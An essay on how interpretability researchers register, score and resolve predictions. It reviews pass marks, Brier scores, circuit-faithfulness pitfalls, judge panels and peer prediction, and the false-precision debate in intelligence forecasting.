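Zhu defined a split as a prediction whose qualitative claim held but whose numerical range failed. Prediction 11 had no numerical range. It was that no existing measure could distinguish either the task pairs or the prompt formats, and it failed as worded because one measure did order the pairs. Prediction 5 also failed as worded, because the result was 12.6% and the predicted range was 4% to 8%. Zhu was stricter in later experiments, counting as failures a ratio of 1.301 where the limit was 1.3 and a predicted decline that one repetition broke by 0.0003.

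Researchers can avoid most splits by writing one claim per line. Zhu did this with the first two predictions, stating the direction and the size separately so that each has a clear outcome.

The four priors recorded as "high" are a bigger loss, because a scoring rule gives the most weight to confident predictions and these were Zhu's most confident. If "high" is taken to mean 90%, the score for all fourteen predictions is 0.165 with the three splits counted as held and 0.308 with them counted as failed. The two "high" predictions that clearly held were also fairly safe; one was that the software checks would pass.

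### Predictions made after earlier results

Zhu fixed the fourteen predictions in stages, writing the first seven after two pilot runs but before the main measurements, and at least the next six after seeing the results of those measurements. Three of the first seven had numerical priors, and only one of these three held, giving a Brier score of 0.31. The three predictions about erasure (8 to 10) all held, giving a better score of 0.19. The improvement may be due to what Zhu learned from the first results, or to luck.

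Researchers can properly make predictions in stages, provided each prediction comes before its own data. Ge (2026) followed this rule in *Coverage, Not Credit*, a study of training methods outside interpretability. After eight repetitions gave an ambiguous result, Ge decided to run twelve more and fixed the criteria for those. Ge treated only the twelve new repetitions as a test and reported the combined result of all twenty as a description.

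Zhu's follow-up experiments contain another 18 predictions with a numerical prior and a clear outcome. Their average prior was 53%, but only five (28%) held. If the predictions had been independent and Zhu well calibrated, the chance of five or fewer holding would have been about 2%. But several tested variants of the same idea, so the 18 were not independent, and the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than the 2% implies.

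| | Number | Average prior | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 50% or more | 21 | 61% | 10 (48%) |
| Prior below 50% | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| All 27 | 27 | 55% | 10 (37%) |

The Brier score for all 27 predictions is 0.233, which is what someone who knew the overall hit rate would have scored by saying 37% every time. The larger set does show some resolution, because none of the six predictions that Zhu considered unlikely came true. Four of the six were that erasing the interference would repair a collapsed merge. Zhu expected each of these four to fail, giving them probabilities between 25% and 35%, but a list of passes and failures would record only that they failed.

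### A ledger with falsifiers

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models, some of which learned a grammar rule and then lost it. Under this rule, a model should prefer "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because". One model reached 94% accuracy on such items by step 925 of training and fell to nearly zero by step 3,500, although its training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a model keeps a rule if the training text supports it often enough. They could destroy the rule by changing pronouns in the text, but adding supporting sentences to a text on which a model had lost the rule didn't bring it back.

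The authors registered 42 predictions with pass marks but no probabilities. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, either because a measuring instrument failed its own preconditions or because an edit to the text damaged unrelated abilities. These criteria sometimes excluded predictions that would otherwise have passed. At one dose, the model stopped following the rule in all three repetitions, as predicted, but in two of them the edit had also damaged its ability to choose between "a" and "an", so two predictions became unscoreable.

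The pass rate is 65% excluding the unscoreable predictions. Including them, it would range from 52% if they had all failed to 71% if they had all passed. Excluding them is harmless only if the reason a test broke down is unrelated to whether the hypothesis was true.

Li and Sreedhar also named a falsifier for seven of their ten groups of predictions, a result they agreed in advance would count against the central claim. Two of these results occurred: extra support failed to restore the rule, and a model that should have lost the rule ended with 77% accuracy. The second counted against their account of the mechanism, in which a more frequent pattern displaces the rule, but they kept most of that account because a separate prediction about its timing had succeeded.

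In another group both predictions failed, but the results did not trigger the falsifier. The authors had expected rules with more support to do better within each set of models trained on web text. The correlation was +0.80 in one set and −0.50 in the other two, with only three or four rules in each. They concluded that the qualitative theory survived. That may be right, but their falsifier required the rules with the least support to recover while those with the most support died, and a theory can be badly wrong without producing a result that extreme. Credences stated before and after the test would have shown how much the two failures changed the authors' minds.

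The ledger also gives every prediction equal weight. One successful prediction was that a tiny amount of extra support would not restore the rule, which is uninformative because even a large amount did not restore it. One failed prediction missed by only 0.008. Another was that a control test would break down at the highest dose. The control held up, which made the main results easier to interpret.

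### Six predictions for each of five models

Language models sometimes get a single plus or minus sign wrong in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. In one such case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers that write the sign, then tried to flip wrong minus signs by subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations. They made six predictions for each of five models and reserved 2,253 cases for the tests.

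The authors withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything. Of the remaining 29 predictions, 23 passed, five were near-misses and one was a clear miss. The most interesting passes were for Phi-4, where the authors had predicted that the layers would be easy to locate but that the intervention would hardly work, flipping at most 10% of signs. The intervention flipped 6 of 145 signs, or 4.1%.

The total of 23 depends on some debatable classifications. It includes a test on Llama that the authors added later and labelled exploratory. Without that test, the count is 22 of 28. Phi and Mistral each passed one part of a prediction and narrowly missed the other, Phi with 92.2% against a threshold of 95% and Mistral with 55.7% against a threshold of 60%. Phi's result counts as a pass and Mistral's as a near-miss because the plan for Phi specified that the pooled result would decide.

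The pass marks also differed between models. Phi and Mistral both have 40 layers, and the authors predicted that in both the wrong sign would usually peak at layer 30 or later. For determinants, "usually" meant at least 80% of errors in Phi but only 40% in Mistral, which passed with 52%. The authors sensibly based the marks on what they already knew about each model, but as a result, passes for different models are not equivalent.

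Four of the five near-misses were in Gemma. The authors had chosen to test it at layers 55 and 58, but the new data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. They kept the original layers for scoring and accepted the near-misses. The clear miss arose similarly in Qwen, where a separation they had predicted at layers 75 and 78 appeared only at layer 79.

### A reversal in Gemma's features

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted more holonomy on planes spanned by two active SAE features than on planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, and tested this in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is roughly how far a pair of axes has turned after being carried around a small loop, and it indicates how curved a space is.

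The plan required an increase of at least 25%, or 0.223 on a natural-log scale. The prediction would count as corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above this threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below it, and inconclusive if the interval included it. Comparisons that the data couldn't support would count as undefined.

The experiment used 390 starting points. Planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy, with an estimate of −0.294 and an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the prediction was clearly false. Richards also predicted that holonomy would rise with the size of the activation's component in the plane, but the estimate was −0.094, with an interval from −0.227 to 0.039. This prediction also counts as falsified, although the data are compatible with no effect. A third prediction, about the order of three kinds of plane, was undefined because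 the randomly chosen planes were too different from the others to match.

Richards calls the main result a reversal. The interval does exclude zero, but the threshold for passing was set for an increase, at +0.223. The interval includes −0.223, so by the same standard a prediction of materially less holonomy would have been inconclusive.

### What a pass mark does and what a credence does

| | Predictions | Passed | Failed | Neither |
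|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu (original study) | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 split |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 unscoreable |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 30 | 23 | 6, including 5 near-misses | 1 without a pass mark |
| Richards | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 undefined |

Of the 76 predictions that clearly passed or failed, 52 (68%) passed. Authors choose their own pass marks and can raise their pass rate by choosing easy ones, so this result doesn't mean that Agarwal and colleagues understood their networks better than Richards did.

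A pass mark defines what counts as success, which several of the questions about the maze network left open. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that an author whose claim misses a numerical pass mark can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. A pass mark is also useful for a single prediction, whereas checking calibration takes dozens of predictions.

But a pass mark doesn't show whether the test was hard. McCann set four bars for a complete description of a small network that checks brackets. One compared the description's weights with the network's, and the description was bound to meet it because it was a rewritten version of those same weights. Two others required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing a component. The first prediction method reached at most 0.585, so McCann replaced it with one whose predictions are mathematically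 equal to the measurements, apart from small numerical errors, and which therefore met both bars. The fourth bar, which compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, was a real test, and the network missed it by a factor of 1.74.

McCann explains this openly and treats the three passes as checks on the software. Still, a threshold fixed in advance offers little protection if the method can change afterwards. A stated probability would have helped, because anyone writing one beside the revised thresholds would have put it close to 100%, and readers would have known that the passes were weak evidence.

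Predictions can also pass by chance. Zhu often relied on three repetitions, as did Li and Sreedhar, and Zhu commonly required all three to go in the predicted direction. If the direction were random, such a test would pass one time in eight. In Ge's study, a safeguard had to recover at least 60% of a loss and recovered 80%, but with six repetitions the loss was not statistically significant.

Readers can also use credences to see what the authors learned about their own judgement. If Agarwal and colleagues had given each of their 29 predictions an 80% chance, they would have expected about 23 to pass, and 23 did. At 95% they would have expected 27 or 28, and at 60% about 17. Without credences, the published scorecard is compatible with good calibration, overconfidence or underconfidence. Readers also can't tell how surprising the result for Phi was. In the earlier data, removing the chosen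 layers together had almost no effect on that model, so the authors may have been nearly sure that the intervention would fail.

It takes little effort for a researcher to state the pass mark, the chance that the test will be valid, and the chance of a pass if it is. If she puts those chances at 80% and 70%, her forecast is 56% for a pass, 24% for a failure and 20% for an unscoreable result, and she can score that forecast whichever happens.

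### Private records and public registries

Readers have to trust that the predictions came first, because the researchers kept the records themselves, mostly in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents and from the version before it, so nobody can alter an old version without changing every later identifier. However, the dates come from the author's computer, and an author can rewrite the whole history before publishing it. A Git record made public only with the paper is therefore weak evidence of when the predictions were written.

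The published accounts contain some inconsistencies. Zhu dates the first version of the plan to 2 August 2026 and published in the same month, but describes two of the data sets as "frozen months apart". Agarwal and colleagues note that the frozen plan for Mistral still has the heading "DRAFT". Their main text also lists Gemma's frozen layers as 58 and 60, while their scorecard lists 55 and 58. These may all be write-up errors. Readers can check the plans for Gemma and Mistral in the public repository, but they can't check the dates that way.

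A third-party registry, such as the Open Science Framework, keeps a read-only copy of a plan and dates it independently. It can also reveal plans that never led to a paper, which would otherwise stay hidden if a researcher wrote several and published only the one that worked. Some journals review the plan before the data exist, a format known as registered reports. Even the informal questionnaire and forecasts from Turner and Casper had some of these advantages, because they appeared on public forums before the results were published.

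The many failed predictions in these papers are some evidence of honesty, since someone inventing a record would probably have made it more flattering. But an invented record could also include failures, because admitting a few makes the successes more believable, and a surprising reversal can be easier to publish than a confirmation.

Registering a prediction also doesn't prove that nobody looked at the data first. Medical researchers who register a trial before recruiting patients can't know the results, because the patients haven't been treated yet. Interpretability experiments are much faster. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and all their training together took about 36 processor-hours. Anyone could run such an experiment in secret and register the result as a prediction the next day.

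As a precaution, Li and Sreedhar trained 18 further models with new random seeds and have not examined them. They registered two predictions about these models and will score each prediction only once. Outsiders again have to trust that nobody has looked at the models. But training them took only about eight processor-hours and the code is public, so a sceptic can train a fresh set with different seeds and score the same predictions on models that Li and Sreedhar have never seen.

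## Deciding afterwards whether a mechanistic hypothesis was true

A pass mark lets researchers decide what an experiment showed, but not whether the mechanism behind the prediction exists. If a researcher put 80% on a mechanism, that forecast can't be given a Brier score until somebody decides whether the claim was true. That decision can be hard, and claims about circuits are a useful example because researchers make many of them and have fairly standard tests for them.

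### How researchers propose and test a circuit

Researchers usually start from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and so have different correct answers. They patch activations from one input into the run on the other and see which components change the answer. Each component needs its own run, so automated methods estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two inputs by the average slope of the output with respect to that activation, measured at several points between the inputs. The highest-scoring components form the proposed circuit.

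The two standard tests are whether a circuit is necessary (removing it damages performance) and whether it is sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone). To test sufficiency, researchers replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or activations from another input (resampling). They then measure faithfulness, which is how closely the output matches that of the intact network.

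*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the network's intermediate steps. Circuit claims are usually about these steps, but the tests mostly measure outputs.

### Circuits that pass and remain doubtful

Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested two further properties of circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, the name task from *Interpretability in the Wild* and school science questions. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter for every example of a task. It is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they found the 10% of components that mattered most.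 They defined the task's circuit as the components in that top 10% for at least half of the examples.

They first treated attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components. An MLP block is the part of a layer that transforms each position's activations separately. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit came from the task's circuit. On most tasks, removing that circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. But it did only slightly more damage than removing a different task's circuit, by an average of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. With single neurons as components, that difference rose to 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of each example's circuit came from the task's circuit.

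The hypothesis "These components are the circuit for science questions" can therefore pass the necessity test even if the components have little to do with science questions in particular. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the overlap may be real, since the models could reuse the same general mechanisms for many tasks. The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. A second method found circuits that overlapped with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task by only 0.23 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

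Whether two networks are judged to share a circuit can also depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of one transformer to predict the next step of a proof, and compared an ordinary version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Their top ten attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, and much less when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to a random baseline. Anyone forecasting whether two networks share a circuit should choose the comparison rule first.

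*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines claims about small groups of neurons. In one study, a small model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, so Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular country.

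In a second study, three models answered questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question ("Who is the main character?") made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce this effect. The group matters in those cases, but it would be false to claim that the model depends on one particular set of neurons. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had found the same kind of ambiguity in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, where incompatible explanations met the same criteria.

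### When the faithfulness score favours the worse circuit

One might hope to settle such disputes by choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they computed a faithfulness score F, based on how far its output probabilities were from the intact model's, and a behavioural score Q, the share of answers on unseen prompts that matched the intact model's. (For one task they used the share of correct answers instead.) They called a pair misranked if

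Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that someone who selected by faithfulness would choose W, the circuit that reproduces the behaviour less well.

Resampling gave misranking rates between 13.2% and 24.4% for circuits that four automated methods produced on four tasks in pretrained language models. Most of these mistakes were small, with the chosen circuit matching on average only one or two percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit. In a separate experiment with altered versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, and the average loss with zeros was about 26 points. However, Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampling, which gives that method an advantage in the comparison.

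Their explanation is that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so the score partly measures how well the circuit performs on unnatural inputs. To check this, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, but counted a success only if the same selection also worked on new prompts. This is fairly good evidence for their explanation, but Q still measures behaviour, so a circuit with a high Q could reach the right answers by different steps.

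### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a successful intervention can mislead. The intervention is to patch along a single direction in a layer's activations instead of replacing the whole activation. This can change the model's answer even when the direction doesn't store the relevant information.

Suppose a layer has two directions at right angles. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would change the answer if it were active, but it is inactive on both prompts. Written as (first, second), the activation is (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

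B + (v·A − v·B)v = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch switches on the second direction, which was at 0 on both prompts. The answer changes as though v stored the difference between the prompts, but the network never used v that way.

Makelov and colleagues found this in the name task. An optimisation method picked out a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to hold the positions of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. A forecast that patching this direction would change the answer would have been correct, even though the layer doesn't normally supply the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing a layer can change a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't store that fact.

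They found another direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They did not conclude that the method is useless. Later work on SAEs found a similar problem. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which makes it harder to treat either set as the model's true features.

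### Validation, identification and strong language

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often report a validation score where they need an argument for identification, a reason why the evidence singles out this mechanism over its rivals. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that such an argument requires: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how the second assumption can fail. Lin and Liu want researchers to state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions were false.

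Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, three did so in part, and two kept them apart. In a second audit of 30 papers, 19 or 26 made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between two coders. None of the 30 was recorded as having a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section would rarely appear. On the stricter count, two of seven papers on activation patching made the substitution, compared with all six on SAEs. Lin and Liu partly credit the work on illusions for the difference, which is plausible, but the comparison involves very few papers.

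Wording adds to the problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the strength of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them, using a ladder of three rungs. The lowest rung is association, which a probe can give evidence of, and the word "predicts" belongs there. The middle rung is intervention, which an ablation or patch gives evidence about, and "causally affects" belongs there. The highest rung covers counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular input, and claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. "Encodes" and "the circuit" belong on this rung.

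In 53.5% of the 185 scorable claims, the language was on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two for 12.4%. Such gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

A language model made the original annotations. The researchers checked 43 of the 186 claims against the papers and found that 84% of those 43 needed no correction. When seven language models classified the claims again, they agreed moderately on the strength of the language (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The codebook also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Excluding the gaps that rested only on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47.0%. The study measures how readers could understand the claims, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

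When a hypothesis uses a vague word like "encodes", the score for a credence in it depends on how the judge reads that word. A researcher who puts 80% on "this head encodes names" gets a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better) if the judge accepts a successful probe as proof, but 0.64 if the judge requires evidence that the network uses the information and finds none.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

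Researchers can avoid this dispute by building the network themselves. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't show which algorithm a network used.

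Sun and Toneva used these networks to validate a way of telling whether two models share an algorithm, but the networks would also make a good test for forecasters. A researcher could study an unlabelled network and divide 100% among the six algorithms. The builder knows which algorithm is correct and can score the forecast by adding up the squared errors, as for the three accounts of the maze network's goals. Giving each algorithm one sixth scores 0.83.

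This measures how well a person recognises mechanisms in constructed networks, and the skill may not carry over to networks that learned from ordinary text. Geng and colleagues found that resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs of automatically discovered circuits in pretrained models, but 8.7% in a collection of partly synthetic networks with known mechanisms. Also, if every network contains one of the six listed algorithms, the catch-all hypothesis is never true. The builder could fix this by planting an unlisted algorithm in some of the networks.

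A hypothesis should count as true if it matches the planted mechanism, not if it has the best score. In one of the partly synthetic networks, the planted circuit reproduced 97.3% of the network's answers, while the circuits that EAP-IG found reproduced 99.8% on average.

### Named interventions and replication

Forecasts of named interventions test whether a researcher can predict what changing the network will do, which is often what a user of the explanation needs. They can't distinguish rival hypotheses that imply the same result. In Yavuz's study of capitals, a forecast that zeroing the 12 neurons would reduce the preference by at least 20% would have succeeded whether or not the neurons carried information about the country. Replacing their values with those from another question would have distinguished these cases. The forecast should also specify the replacement values, since zeros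 and resampled activations can give opposite results.

Replication by another team guards against bugs, lucky samples and selective reporting. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that re-runs interpretability research, and tried it on 30 projects, ten by humans and twenty by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The standard was strict, since one failed item in any of three runs was enough. Many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, and a claim can be true even if its code doesn't run. In a more worrying case, a correlation reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 because the original project had evaluated it on only a subset of the examples.

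The agent's verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 they missed. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. These results suggest that re-running a project could become a way to settle part of a claim with little effort, although the experts were three of the paper's authors and each project was checked by only one of them.

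Setting a deadline for replication is more reliable than waiting for somebody's next paper, but the question needs a rule for what happens if nobody tries to replicate the result. Replication is also evidence only that a result is stable. If a second team patched along the illusory direction that Makelov and colleagues described, the model's answer would change again.

### Judges and peer prediction

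A panel of judges can consider all the evidence, including alternative explanations that no single experiment rules out. But its verdict measures what informed people accept, and they may share a mistake or disagree about the criteria. In Lin and Liu's larger audit, the two coders agreed on only 57% of papers about how fully the authors had disclosed their assumptions, which is little better than chance given how often each coder used each label (kappa was 0.26). A panel therefore needs a written rule and some practice cases. Its members shouldn't see the credences, and they should come from outside the team so that authors don't settle their own questions, as happened in the maze project.

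The rule for combining votes matters too. If a share s of the judges call the claim true, a credence of p has an average Brier score across the judges of

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

If three of the five judges vote in favour, a researcher who said 95% scores 0.36 by this average and one who said 60% scores 0.24. If a simple majority decides, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. Averaging rewards a researcher for predicting how divided the judges will be, while the majority rule gives the same score for a three-to-two vote as for a unanimous one.

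Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers, so nobody has to decide whether the hypothesis was true. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) proposes a version in which people state probabilities one after another and the process stops at random. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns a logarithmic score that uses the last person's probability in place of the outcome, so if that person says 80%, an earlier answer of 80% scores highest.

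Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest answers are an equilibrium (nobody gains by lying if the others are honest), provided that the last person has enough independent private information. That condition is hard to meet in interpretability. If everyone has read the same paper with the same misleading patching result, they can all agree and be wrong. The proof is about incentives, and the paper leaves experiments with real people to future work.

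There is little practical evidence on how well prediction markets work when they pay out on opinions rather than results. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the markets for Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the results, so this doesn't show how people behave when they know that only opinions will count. According to the survey, ordinary markets settled this way probably wouldn't work, because nothing outside the market ties the price to the truth.

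### Scoring a hypothesis by what it implies

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 300 tasks from 14 scientific fields, using a benchmark that scores free-text explanations. The mechanisms come from natural science, but the method could also work for neural networks.

For each task, the researchers took a mechanism from a published paper, wrote it as equations and used the equations to generate results under conditions from a real dataset. In a chemistry example, the conditions are the concentration of a reactant, the state of the catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment and the stage of the reaction. An agent sees some of the results and writes a hypothesis. The researchers hold back a set of comparisons, each between two conditions that differ in exactly one respect. The equations determine whether the outcome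 rises, falls or stays the same.

A separate language model, the interpreter, reads only the hypothesis and a description of each comparison. It assigns a probability to each of the three directions, and the researchers compute a logarithmic score and how often the direction with the highest probability is correct. The agent doesn't answer the comparisons itself, because it might use things it noticed in the data but left out of the hypothesis.

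| Text given to the interpreter | Right direction, easy tasks | Right direction, hard tasks | Log score, hard tasks (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.13 |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.54 |
| Best agent's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% | 1.32 |
| Hypothesis from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% | 3.15 |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% | 2.00 |

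Even when given a description of the true mechanism in words, the interpreter gets about one hard comparison in six wrong, so the benchmark penalises vague hypotheses as well as wrong ones. Assigning each direction a probability of one third would give a log score of 1.10, while the best agent scored 1.32 on hard tasks (lower is better). The interpreter was therefore too confident when it read that agent's hypotheses, though missing answers, which count as "nothing", may explain part of the poor score. The interpreter also scored worse than this uniform guess when it had no hypothesis, so its own assumptions affect the results.

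To test a claim about an attention head, a colleague could prepare a hidden list of ablations and patches. A person or model that had read only the written hypothesis could then predict whether each one would raise, lower or barely change the correct name's logit. Comparing these predictions with the results would show how much the hypothesis implies and how often it is right. A wrong hypothesis could still predict the directions correctly, so the list should include interventions for which known rival hypotheses predict different results.

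### A worked record for a copying head

The following record is invented. A researcher is studying head 17.4 (head 4 in layer 17) of a language model, using sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 December 2026, in a public registry |
| Claim | On these sentences, head 17.4 copies whichever name it attends to, and so raises that name's logit |
| Credences | Copies names 50%, only marks where names occur 15%, catch-all 35% |
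| Who judges the forecasts | A colleague runs the registered code and reports the numbers |
| Who judges the claim | Three outsiders, who don't see the credences, vote by 30 June 2027. Two votes decide. They ask whether another team's results with new names fit copying better than any rival account |
| What makes a forecast void | The model prefers the correct name in under 90% of the test sentences, or the median copy score of 20 random heads is above 40% |
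| What makes the vote void | No other team has repeated the tests by 31 May 2027 |

The claim is that the head copies names, not that it does nothing else, so finding a second function wouldn't make the claim false. An awkward or borderline result doesn't make a forecast void.

She then registers three forecasts. The middle columns give the chance of a pass under each hypothesis, and the chances under the catch-all are rough guesses.

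| Test and pass mark | Date | If it copies | If it marks | If catch-all | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score above 80% on 500 names | 9 December | 95% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Replacing the head's output with its output on sentences with unrelated names lowers the average logit difference by at least 20% | 11 December | 60% | 5% | 40% | 45% |
| Patching in the head's output from a sentence about other people raises the logit of the name it attended to there, in at least 90% of 500 sentences | 14 December | 90% | 5% | 20% | 53% |

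The first forecast is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.595, or about 60%. She puts the second below 50%, even though copying is her leading hypothesis, because backup heads might take over. The third tests whether the head carries the identity of a particular name. Yavuz's neurons in the capitals task did not appear to carry the identity of a particular country.

Suppose the first and third tests pass and the second fails. Her three forecasts have an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.20 + 0.22)/3 = 0.19, and those questions are closed. Her credence in copying has meanwhile changed. If the tests are independent given each hypothesis, the three hypotheses now have weights of

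Copies: 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.171
Marks: 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.001
Catch-all: 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.013

and the probability of copying is 0.171 divided by their sum, or 93%. The failed test counted against copying, but the two successes outweighed it. The figure would be only 56% if an unknown mechanism had an 80% chance of passing the first test and the same chance of passing the third.

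The panel's vote will settle the claim, but she has to forecast the vote too. She thinks the judges have an 85% chance of voting yes if the head copies names, 5% if it only marks them and 25% if the catch-all hypothesis is true. Her forecast of a yes vote was therefore 52% on 7 December, and with a credence of 93% in copying it should now be 81%. If the judges vote yes, these two forecasts score 0.23 and 0.04. If nobody repeats the tests by the end of May, neither forecast gets a score, and she will have three scored forecasts but no score for her credence.

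## Geopolitical forecasting and the charge of false precision

In that invented record, the researcher puts the chance of a yes vote at 52%, based partly on likelihoods she guessed. A sceptic could fairly object that nobody can tell a 52% chance from a 50% chance, and that the extra digit makes a guess look like a measurement. Intelligence analysts, like interpretability researchers, work from incomplete evidence about things they can't see directly, and they have argued over the same objection since at least 1964. Psychologists and political scientists have tested it on a large scale in that field.

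### Why intelligence agencies prefer words

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the objection from Mark Lowenthal's standard textbook on intelligence. Lowenthal warns that a numerical probability may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction, and thinks the analyst is relying on gut feeling. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason for using words instead of numbers, writing that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

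The charge of false precision combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others. One is that the digits hold no information beyond a rough category such as "likely". Another is that readers will trust a number too much and act on weak evidence. A third is that analysts may think about uncertainty in words and make worse judgements when they have to express that uncertainty in numbers. If analysts tend to be overconfident, rough categories might also make them more accurate, because "very likely" commits them to less than 97% does.

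Verbal estimates can mislead too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of succeeding, but their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the digits in a probability hold information. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The data cover 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions by 1,832 people who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

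The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of expressions from "remote" to "almost certain".

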